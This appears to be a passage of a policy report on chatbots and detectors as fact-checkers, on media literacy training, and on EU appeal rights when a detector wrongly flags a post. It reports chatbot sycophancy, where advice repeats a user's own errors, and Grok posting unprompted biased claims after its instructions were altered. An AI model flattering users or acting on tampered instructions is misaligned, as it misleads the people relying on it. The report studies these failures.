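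Comparing chatbots with search engines is fairer than expecting perfection, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often search instead. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made this comparison using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

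In July 2026 the six most popular chatbots in the United States correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than search engines to leave a false story entirely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results were more likely to do so than the ordinary links below them, though results varied a lot by product. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

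Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is reasonable, since state propaganda is only a small part of what people ask about. The test also contained only false stories, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The test can't measure how often a chatbot would wrongly dismiss something like the pharmacist's notice.

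### Do people judge better after reading the answer?

A correct answer helps only if it changes what people believe. Researchers measure this with discernment, which is how much more a person believes or shares true content than false content. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points. If a tool makes that person doubt all headlines equally, both figures fall by the same amount and discernment stays the same.

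DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Each saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw human fact-checks, a third saw checks written by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click to open ChatGPT's checks.

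| | ChatGPT: "true" | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not improve participants' discernment between true and false headlines. Among participants who had to see the checks, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones shrank by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks widened that gap by 18 points.

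The difference came mainly from the true headlines. Human fact-checks raised belief in them by almost 16 points and barely changed belief in the false ones, perhaps because participants already doubted most of those. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it could offer little of this benefit. It also did harm, lowering belief by about 13 points in true headlines it mislabelled as false and raising belief by about 9 points in false headlines it was unsure about.

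When participants could choose, they opened the checks for slightly more than half of the headlines. Those who opened a check that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't open it. This comparison can't show that reading the check caused the belief, because participants chose which checks to open and may have chosen headlines they already found believable.

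Renault and colleagues got a much better result in their own experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading checks by Grok or Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that the checks had improved. ChatGPT 3.5 relied on its training data and often replied that a story was possible but that it had no information about it. Grok and Perplexity can look up current information, so they can confirm a true story as well as reject a false one. However, the experiments also used different material and different measures of belief, and neither varied only the model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Both experiments were also surveys, whereas someone who questions a post in their own feed may care more about the answer, or may want it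 only to win an argument.

When Renault and colleagues disclosed which model had written a check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. AI may still have an advantage over human fact-checkers with some audiences. Research described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025) suggests that labels attributed to AI may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation from other Republicans. But a chatbot loses some of that advantage once people associate it with a political side. Hiding its name might make its checks more persuasive, but users then could not consider its record or its owner's interests.

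### What happens during breaking news

A chatbot can find little reliable evidence about a new rumour, and war creates this problem on a much larger scale. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with verification or misinformation.

An AI-generated video that seemed to show a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv got over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before the post had a Community Note, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. Others placed the damage in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited text that did not appear in the video. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

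Each user normally saw only one of these answers, presented as if it were Grok's settled view. If the replies were independent, someone who asked twice would have had about a 43% chance of getting one answer that confirmed the damage and one that didn't. Asking again is therefore an easy way to discover that an answer is unstable. Mike Caulfield, who built the overnight photograph checker, told NPR that telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and try again also usually produces a better response.

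Repeated answers are no more reliable when they all rely on the same bad reports. In another case from that war, Grok confirmed that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings was real, partly because reputable news outlets were reporting real strikes on the city, though those reports had nothing to do with the video. Asking a second chatbot may not help either. NewsGuard found that the X accounts of both Grok and Perplexity confirmed a false claim that China had sent cargo planes of military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact.

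Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent hiding in Israel. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim. That was useful, though less satisfying than the verdict people had asked for.

These failures continued after the June war. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News reports that after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified a deepfake of Australia's prime minister cancelling all Pakistani visas as authentic. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports other false answers from Grok about the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for fast-moving news or images of conflict, but cites research that found its answers are right more often than wrong overall and improve with time.

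Other chatbots make similar mistakes. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors over five months, many of them about pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and a version of Google's Gemini all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. This list doesn't provide an error rate, and newer models may do better. But it shows that these tools were still unreliable in mid-2026 at judging whether a picture was genuine, which is one of the things people most need to know in a crisis.

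Answers also improved somewhat when fact-checkers worked quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracks how Grok used the work of Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, when war broke out again on 28 February 2026. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had done so 560 times in 17 languages.

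Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, that killed 160 children and five staff. Posts claimed that genuine footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced the key footage to the school within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited this finding. ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work matters, and it counted citations rather than correct answers. Still, the case suggests that chatbots could help a small team reach people who would never visit its website, provided they can read its articles. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' web crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

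### Do chatbot checks replace Community Notes?

If users can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they may see less reason to write or rate a Community Note. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this idea. They used data from the three months before Grok launched in X's threads to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all declined by statistically significant amounts. Renault and colleagues also found that proposed notes fell substantially. They suggest that chatbots may substitute for notes, but say their data don't establish the cause.

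The projection is based on only three months of data, from about December 2024 to early March 2025, a period that included a change of American president. If contributors were unusually active then, their activity would have fallen afterwards even without Grok. X may also have changed other features around the same time.

Bobek and colleagues, by contrast, see Grok as an early complement to Community Notes rather than a replacement. They found that the posts users questioned overlapped little with those that received notes, and that a question to Grok did not predict whether contributors would later correct the post. But they compared individual posts, which can miss a general loss of interest in writing notes. A contributor who gives up on Community Notes stops writing notes on all posts, including those nobody has asked Grok about.

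Most posts that people question Grok about have no visible note for it to replace. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of posts (968) ended up with a note on display, and only 55 of those already had one before the first question to Grok. A typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that question, while Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. If Grok does displace notes, the damage comes later, when contributors stop doing work that could still have produced a note seen by far more people than a reply to one user.

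A drop in human notes would also leave Grok with less evidence to draw on. When a Community Note eventually appeared under the Tel Aviv airport video, Grok began citing it within about a minute. It used the note 67 times to explain that the video was inauthentic, although it still got some replies wrong.

Since these studies collected their data, questions to Grok have begun to help bring posts to AI note writers. Asking Grok may therefore discourage a person from writing a note while prompting an AI to write one. The total number of notes can rise even as people contribute less, so researchers measuring displacement should count human notes and ratings separately from AI notes.

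### Tools that work outside the public thread

Public replies have a great advantage over private ones because outsiders can find the mistakes. DFRLab could compare hundreds of answers about one video because they were all on X. If fifty customers asked a private chatbot about the pharmacist's notice, only the company that runs it could make the same comparison. But private tools let people ask about a sensitive illness without telling their followers, and give them less reason to use the answer to embarrass someone.

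A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can check a page without making the reader copy it into a chatbot. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* describes one that lets a language model search the web for current information. If such a tool waits for a click instead of checking every page, its warnings are much more likely to be right, because readers will mostly use it on pages they already doubt, and more of those pages are false. Waiting for a click also avoids sending the company behind the tool a record of everything the person reads.

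An extension can also rely on people the reader already trusts. Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024), in *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, built one called Trustnet. Users assess the accuracy of articles, videos or posts and choose whose assessments to see. When they open a page, any assessments from those people appear beside it. The extension also marks links to other pages these people have assessed and fades links to those they consider inaccurate.

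Thirty-two people used Trustnet for two weeks and assessed at least two items a day. They differed in what they thought was worth checking, and their choices also differed from what professional fact-checkers usually cover. On foreign affairs, some wanted to hear from immigrants or from journalists in other countries. Letting readers choose whose assessments to trust avoids many of the disputes about who has standing to call a post false. But if a parent trusts only friends who oppose vaccination, the extension may put a tick beside the flu hoax. The approach also depends on enough people assessing items, and these participants had agreed to do so as part of a study.

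Encryption prevents messaging services such as WhatsApp from reading the messages users send each other. A tipline is a number to which people can forward suspicious messages. Claim-matching software looks for an existing fact-check and sends it back, and new claims can go to a person. If the flu hoax circulates in a family group, the tipline may be the only way a fact-checker learns about it. When nobody has checked the claim, the best automatic reply says so and promises a follow-up, because a language model's guess would go out under the fact-checking organisation's name.

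A public deepfake detector could correctly find no sign of AI in the flu photograph and still mislead someone who wanted to know about the recall. The result should therefore state what the tool examined and suggest looking for an earlier copy of the photograph.

| Tool | Who sees the answer | Main weakness | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reply under a public post | Anyone who opens the thread | Conflicting replies about the same post | Correct all earlier replies together |
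| Private chatbot | The person who asked | Outsiders can't find its errors | Regular independent tests |
| AI browser extension | The reader | Many wrong warnings if it checks every page | Check only when the reader asks |
| Extension based on trusted people | The reader | Friends may share the same mistake | Show who made each assessment and why |
| Messaging tipline | The sender and the fact-checkers | New claims have to wait | Say that nobody has checked the claim, then follow up |
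| Public deepfake detector | The person who submits the file | The picture's caption may still be false | State what the tool examined and what it can't detect |

### What these tools owe their users

Teaching people to question a chatbot's answers may help, but the companies that build chatbots control most of the information users have for judging those answers. These companies should start by making their chatbots cite specific sources. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren analysed linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence at all. Users can easily open the ministry's recall page, but they can't check a statement like "reports indicate that no recall took place".

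A link is useful only if the page supports the answer. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's chatbot Claude failed to debunk a story than where it succeeded. Tools should therefore attach each link to the sentence it supports and label sources that belong to a government or a party to the dispute.

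Users also need to know how certain an answer is. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots had begun answering every one of NewsGuard's test questions. NewsGuard said this loss of caution had made them more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news. A chatbot should sometimes decline to give a verdict, but it should avoid vague wording when it does, since ChatGPT's vague uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines. If a parent asks about a hoax vaccine recall, "It is possible that the ministry recalled the vaccine" makes the hoax sound plausible. A better answer is "The ministry's recall page listed no flu vaccine at 9.40 this morning", because it states what the tool checked and when, and goes no further than that evidence.

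Any warning about uncertainty also has to come early in the answer. In its test, NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. Meta AI repeated the story and wrongly attributed it to a French magazine. It didn't say that it had found no official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped before then.

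Companies should announce changes that could affect a tool's answers. In 2025 Grok began posting unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, which its maker blamed on an "unauthorized modification", AFP reported. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that assistants can give biased answers after people change the assistants' instructions. Users can't see such changes, so someone who found a chatbot reliable last month may be relying on a very different system today. Each answer should carry a date and the model version, and the company should keep a public log of changes to the model's general instructions. Researchers could use the log to work out when a problem began, though it wouldn't prevent bias.

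A correction should reach people who have already received a wrong answer. In July 2025, Grok named the wrong Indian city as the location of a video of a car hitting a scooter rider. An Alt News journalist replied with a police statement, and Grok then gave the right location. This corrected one thread, because a professional happened to notice the error. Full Fact found that some errors persisted after it published fact-checks. For example, Grok continued to treat an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

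X could do much better, since it knows which of Grok's replies concern the same post. When reliable new evidence appears, it could have Grok check the claim again, correct every earlier reply and notify the people who asked. A private chatbot could show a notice in the original conversation, if the user has agreed to let the company store that conversation. A tipline could message everyone who forwarded the claim. A correction that afternoon could still stop customers from using the faulty batch after they heard that the pharmacist's notice was a hoax.

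Finally, independent researchers should test these tools, whatever the companies' legal liability for false answers. They should test the version that ordinary people use, because Grok did better through its programming interface than on X. They should ask each question several times to catch contradictory answers, and include accurate claims as well as false ones, so that a tool can't score well by rejecting everything. They should also test in several languages. NPR cites a study in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English.

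The test questions also have to change regularly. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Both changes help anyone who types those exact questions, but they would also raise the companies' scores on a repeat of the same test, even if their products were no better at handling the next false story.

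## Does media literacy education make detectors safer to use?

Even a well-tested chatbot will sometimes tell customers that a pharmacist's accurate recall notice is a hoax, and then only the customers can catch the mistake. Media literacy education could make them better at catching it, but it could also make them doubt everything, including the chatbot's correct answers. There is fairly good evidence that lessons help people tell true claims from false ones, but much less on whether they help people overrule a detector that is wrong.

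### Four kinds of lesson

General media literacy teaches who makes media, why, and how to judge it. Lateral reading means judging a source or claim by leaving the page to see what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Advance warning, which psychologists call inoculation or prebunking, teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as appeals to fear, before they meet them. AI literacy covers how AI systems work, how they fail and how to use them well.

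Each kind of lesson would probably lead a person to treat a wrong verdict differently.

| Lesson | The chatbot says the flu hoax is true | The chatbot says the accurate notice is a hoax |
|---|---|---|
| General media literacy | The user asks who posted it and why, and may hesitate | The user may distrust an unfamiliar pharmacy and accept the verdict |
| Lateral reading | The user opens the ministry's recall page and finds no recall | The user opens the same page and finds the batch |
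| Advance warning | The user notices the appeal to fear in "12 deaths" and doubts the verdict | The user may take an alarming notice for manipulation and trust the verdict more |
| AI literacy | The user asks for a source or a second attempt | The user does the same, but still needs something to check the answer against |

Lateral reading is the only one of the four that routinely brings in new evidence, so it should help with both mistakes. It fails if the ministry hasn't published anything yet, or if the user's search leads to an AI summary that repeats the chatbot's error.

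### How much the lessons help

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. Lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary), improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced sharing of misinformation by 1.04. The average trained person did better than about 61% of untrained people on belief and about 78% on discernment. College students benefited more than people recruited through online work platforms, so the averages may be too high for the general public.

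Large trials have found smaller gains in discernment. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar et al.) describes the most convincing one, which covered 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. In about half of the villages, chosen at random, pupils could attend four 90-minute classes on health misinformation. Pupils in the other villages were offered English classes, so that both groups put in similar effort.

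The misinformation classes raised discernment by 0.32 standard deviations. Six of the eight news stories in the test had not come up in class, so the pupils were applying a skill and not just remembering answers. About four months later, a phone survey of 2,059 pupils found that the classes still reduced belief in false claims. But the two courses had different teachers, who may account for some of the effect. Only 19% of the pupils used the internet, so the trial is weak evidence of how they would treat a chatbot.

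Short lessons for adults seem to do less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One group learned to check news outlets by lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence on specific claims. Both lessons slightly improved discernment, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed reliably from the untrained group, which had also improved. Lateral reading has worked better in schools. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a randomised study across an urban school district, students who practised it became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content.

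Researchers disagree about whether longer courses are worth the extra time. The 49-experiment analysis found stronger effects from several sessions than from one, and Amar et al. attribute their result to sustained teaching because briefer programmes in India and Côte d'Ivoire had produced gains of only 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. But Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review of trials in the Global South, concluded that intensive lessons were not necessarily better than light ones. The Bihar trial had no short version of the course, so it can't show whether the length made a difference.

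### When people learn to doubt true claims too

The main objection to these lessons is that they can lower belief in true news as well as false. Most people already err towards disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

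Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for the objection in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong simulated Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news about misinformation. Most of these posts reduced belief in true claims among participants in the United States, Poland or both.

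The results for media literacy were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Ordinary tips on spotting fake news slightly reduced Americans' belief in false claims, and did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland. Tips on spotting biased news, designed as an improvement, reduced belief in true claims in both countries. Neither set of tips made participants better at telling true claims from false ones. All the American effects had disappeared a week later. Each participant also judged only three true claims and two false ones. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust quick tips, but says less about courses lasting several weeks.

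Defenders of media literacy education reply that discernment can rise even when belief in true claims falls. Suppose a lesson has the following effect on one person.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| True claims believed | 70% | 66% |
| False claims believed | 40% | 24% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 42 points |
| Mistakes per 1,000 posts if 5% are false | 305 | 335 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 posts if 50% are false | 350 | 290 |

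This person has become both more sceptical and more discerning. But if they apply the lesson to an ordinary feed in which 5% of posts are false, they make more mistakes than before, because there are so many true posts to doubt. With these figures, the lesson reduces total mistakes only where more than a fifth of posts are false. It could still be worthwhile below that level if believing a false post does more harm than doubting a true one. Teachers can also reduce mistaken doubt by telling people to check only posts that they already doubt or that could affect an important decision.

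The side effect isn't inevitable. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments on advance warning with 37,025 participants. It found that the warnings improved people's ability to tell true from false without increasing their general tendency to answer "false". In Bihar, the classes made pupils slightly more sceptical of true stories, but this effect was no longer detectable four months later. Amar et al. also consider some extra scepticism reasonable there, because the pupils had initially trusted nearly everything.

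Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a lesson designed to avoid the problem. They taught some of their 749 American participants the persuasion strategies most common in 214,646 fact-checked claims, and reminded them that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the lesson. The average gain in discernment was small and could be due to chance, but the gain was clearer on claims about unfamiliar topics, where people most need help.

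The same briefing helped a detector more than it helped people. When GPT-4o-mini judged claims while playing the part of various American adults, the briefing raised its chance of ranking a true claim above a false one from 68% to just over 81%. Human participants improved from 76% to 80%. But without the reminder, information about the strategies made another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, worse at separating true from false, because it judged true claims more sceptically. Both are older models, and all the false claims were AI-generated, but the result suggests that companies should test their detectors for general scepticism, as teachers should test their students.

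### Do lessons help people overrule a wrong answer?

Many people follow AI advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made decisions with an AI that was right 75% of the time. With the simplest display, they followed 68% of its correct advice and overrode 44% of its wrong advice. With a more detailed display that included explanations, they followed 77% of the correct advice but overrode only 35% of the wrong advice. They were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Participants responded correctly only 62% to 67% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

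A lesson that only lowers trust in AI could therefore do harm. The invented detector from earlier in the report makes 75 mistakes in 1,000 posts that a user doubts. If a lesson leads users to reject an extra 5% of the detector's verdicts at random, they will correct about four mistakes and introduce about 46 new ones. AI literacy has to help people work out which verdicts to reject.

A French school study gives some reason to think it can. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 on science problems they could solve with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The researchers supplied a question to ask the chatbot about each problem, but half of the questions left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers. When pupils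 used an incomplete question, those from the workshop asked a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher.

The school assigned whole classes to the two groups according to its timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to verify facts with outside sources, which a customer who got a wrong verdict on the recall notice would need to do.

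Other studies of AI literacy are less encouraging. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who played the part of a language model in training afterwards reported higher AI literacy than 133 people in a control group, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested a lesson about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of participants' final rankings of items by usefulness for survival. The chatbot's advice was worse when it repeated more of a user's own errors, so someone who tells a chatbot "I think this recall is fake" may get that opinion back as advice.

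The people who most need to question a detector may be the least likely to do so. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people checking articles with an AI tool. Participants who worked with data or AI kept tight control of the process, while some with lower data literacy were willing to leave the whole judgement to the tool. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites earlier research in which AI literacy lessons reduced misplaced reliance only among people with certain characteristics.

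Training people to recognise AI-made images has a better record. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that such training helped professional analysts tell real images from generated ones, but also notes that similar courses often make people more suspicious of real images. An analyst with this training could catch some fakes that a synthetic-media detector misses, but might also agree more readily when the detector wrongly flags a genuine photograph.

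### Does relying on a detector weaken people's own judgement?

The earlier experiments on chatbot fact-checks measured what people believed after reading an answer, but not how well they later judged new claims without the chatbot. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, which followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged four pairs of headlines and images, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new pairs alone.

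The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But on the unaided test at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start of the study, and nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could have been due to chance.

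These results show that a month of conversations with the chatbot didn't teach people to detect misinformation, but they don't establish that it damaged their judgement. No group did the same tests without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom may explain the decline, especially as people did better at the start of the next session. Also, 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks.

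The researchers had also removed beforehand six items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants had little reason to distrust it and no practice in overruling it. In ordinary use, a chatbot makes mistakes, which could teach users to be careful or mislead them further.

The chatbot's style may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to detect fakes better before each session's conversation, while those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to do worse. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have adapted its style to people who were already good at the task. Still, a company could easily test a version that asks "Where would the ministry announce a recall?" before giving its verdict.

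None of these studies gave trained and untrained people the same fallible misinformation detector and counted how often each group overruled it. A trial that did so would randomly assign people to four groups. Two would take a course in lateral reading and AI literacy, and two would take an unrelated course of the same length. One group from each pair would then judge claims with a chatbot for a month, while the other judged the same claims without it.

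The chatbot would misjudge both true and false claims as often as it does for ordinary users, and everyone could search the web. Researchers would record how often people overruled its wrong verdicts and its right ones. Then they would take the chatbot away and test all four groups on new claims, immediately and again six months later. If untrained users overrule 40% of wrong verdicts and trained users overrule 50%, a trial with about 390 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each person saw only one wrong verdict. The researchers would have to correct every wrong verdict at the end.

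### Schools, libraries and workplaces

Some countries, such as Finland, have made media literacy part of the school curriculum. The European Commission and the OECD have also published an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists the framework's four areas as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

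The OECD also plans to measure these skills in PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds, which will include media and AI literacy in 2029. ACER, the Australian organisation that will run the survey, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. Under this draft, competent students should be able to read laterally and trace an AI system's claims back to their original sources. In an example task, students can open new tabs and search in a simulated web browser, so the test could record what they do instead of relying on their own reports of how careful they are.

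The draft also tells students to approach media messages with scepticism. If the final test mainly rewards students for finding faults, schools will have a reason to teach general doubt. The test should therefore include accurate AI answers and true news, and students should lose marks for rejecting them. There is still time to make this change, because the OECD will revise the skill levels after a pilot study and a field trial. Even a good test would only show which students have the skills, so countries would need trials like the one in Bihar to find out which lessons work.

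Most people who use chatbots have already left school. The Bihar classes, held in community libraries, offer a possible model for teaching adults, but there is little evidence on adult programmes. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review of community health literacy programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles. In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, people who took a course called MediaWise for Seniors rated their own skills higher afterwards, while a control group's ratings stayed the same. However, pupils' self-ratings in the French school study did not reliably predict how they behaved with a chatbot, so the older adults' ratings should be read with some caution.

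Since 27 July 2026, the amended Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The EU's member states had wanted to make the provision voluntary, but it is still binding in the final text (A&O Shearman, *Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026).

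A platform therefore has to train the reviewers who work with its detector, and a European newsroom has to train its fact-checkers. The provision does not help a parent who asks a chatbot about the flu post at home. An employer might also satisfy it with a short presentation that changes nobody's behaviour. Professionals are known to approve a tool's output out of habit, so employers should check whether trained staff catch more of the detector's mistakes.

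### Does education let companies off the hook?

Critics object that education makes individuals responsible for problems that companies create. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), written for academic librarians, argues that even effective fact-checking lessons depend on students finding the willpower to resist their habits, their attachment to favourite creators and the pull of algorithms. It suggests helping students choose better sources in advance, so they have less to check. This advice is sensible, but students still have to do the work themselves.

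The objection is strongest when a company could correct an error once, at its source, for everyone. If a chatbot wrongly tells fifty customers that a recall notice is a hoax, and each spends three minutes checking, together they spend two and a half hours correcting one mistake. Customers who never took a media literacy course may not check at all.

Detectors can't help with rumours people hear from relatives or on the radio, and someone who can find the ministry's recall page doesn't have to rely on any company's judgement. Governments therefore have good reason to pay for media literacy lessons that work, but they shouldn't accept those lessons as a substitute for a more accurate detector. A company that sponsors media literacy courses should still have to publish how often its chatbot misleads people who have never taken one.

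## Can people appeal when a detector gets their post wrong?

If a detector mistakes the pharmacist's accurate recall notice for the flu hoax, her chance of getting the mistake corrected depends on who acts on the detector's result. She has strong formal rights in only one of the five cases below, when a platform in the EU removes her post.

| What happens to the notice | Is she told? | Who decides her appeal? | How long does it take? | What can be undone? |
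|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform removes it in the EU | Yes, with reasons | The platform, then an outside body if she wants one | Minutes or longer at the platform, then about two months | The removal and any penalty, if the platform agrees |
| A platform removes it elsewhere | Usually, under the platform's own policy | The platform | No general deadline | The same |
| A fact-checker's rating lands on it | Yes | The fact-checker, or Meta if its software made the match | A target of three working days | The label, the demotion and the penalty |
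| A Community Note appears under it | She can see the note | Other contributors, by rating the note | No deadline | The note |
| A chatbot calls it false in public | Only if she finds the reply | Nobody has to decide | No deadline | At best, the chatbot posts a new reply |

### Removal in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, gives the pharmacist three successive rights. First, under Article 17, the platform must send her a statement of reasons. The European Commission says this statement must be clear and specific, and cite the law or platform rule behind the decision. The platform must also disclose any use of automated tools.

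Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If her post broke no rule, the platform has to reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the article's text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

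That wording may not guarantee that a person reads her complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that it allows staff to supervise the process without examining each case. On this reading, a second detector could reject her complaint while a supervisor checked only a sample. The reading fits the text, but it gives her little protection if the second detector confuses the same two claims.

Platforms seem to handle appeals differently. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026) says that specialised human moderators review all appeals against removals, and that users have 180 days to appeal. Meta gives no such assurance in its equivalent report, but it publishes how long appeals take on Facebook. For removals over health misinformation, voter interference or inauthentic behaviour in the second half of 2025, the median was about four minutes in Germany and two in France. Either software settles many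 of these appeals or reviewers spend very little time on them. In two minutes, a reviewer could notice that "one batch" differs from "every batch", but could not call a ministry to check a claim.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The finding is an accusation that Meta can contest.

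If the platform rejects the pharmacist's complaint, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified outside body. The platform has to engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but not X. The body's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, and they took an average of 65 days per decision in the year to March 2026. A dispute submitted on 2 November would typically end in early January, when the pharmacist's customers would probably already have used the faulty batch.

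### Do demotion, labels and notes count?

Articles 17 and 20 cover demotion as well as removal. Article 17 requires a platform to explain a demotion if it imposed it because the post was illegal or broke the platform's terms. Meta keeps fact-checking penalties separate from penalties for breaking its Community Standards, so it could argue that a post rated False has not broken its terms. This argument is weak because Meta's published rules provide for the demotion. The Commission also says users can challenge "shadow bans", or hidden demotions.

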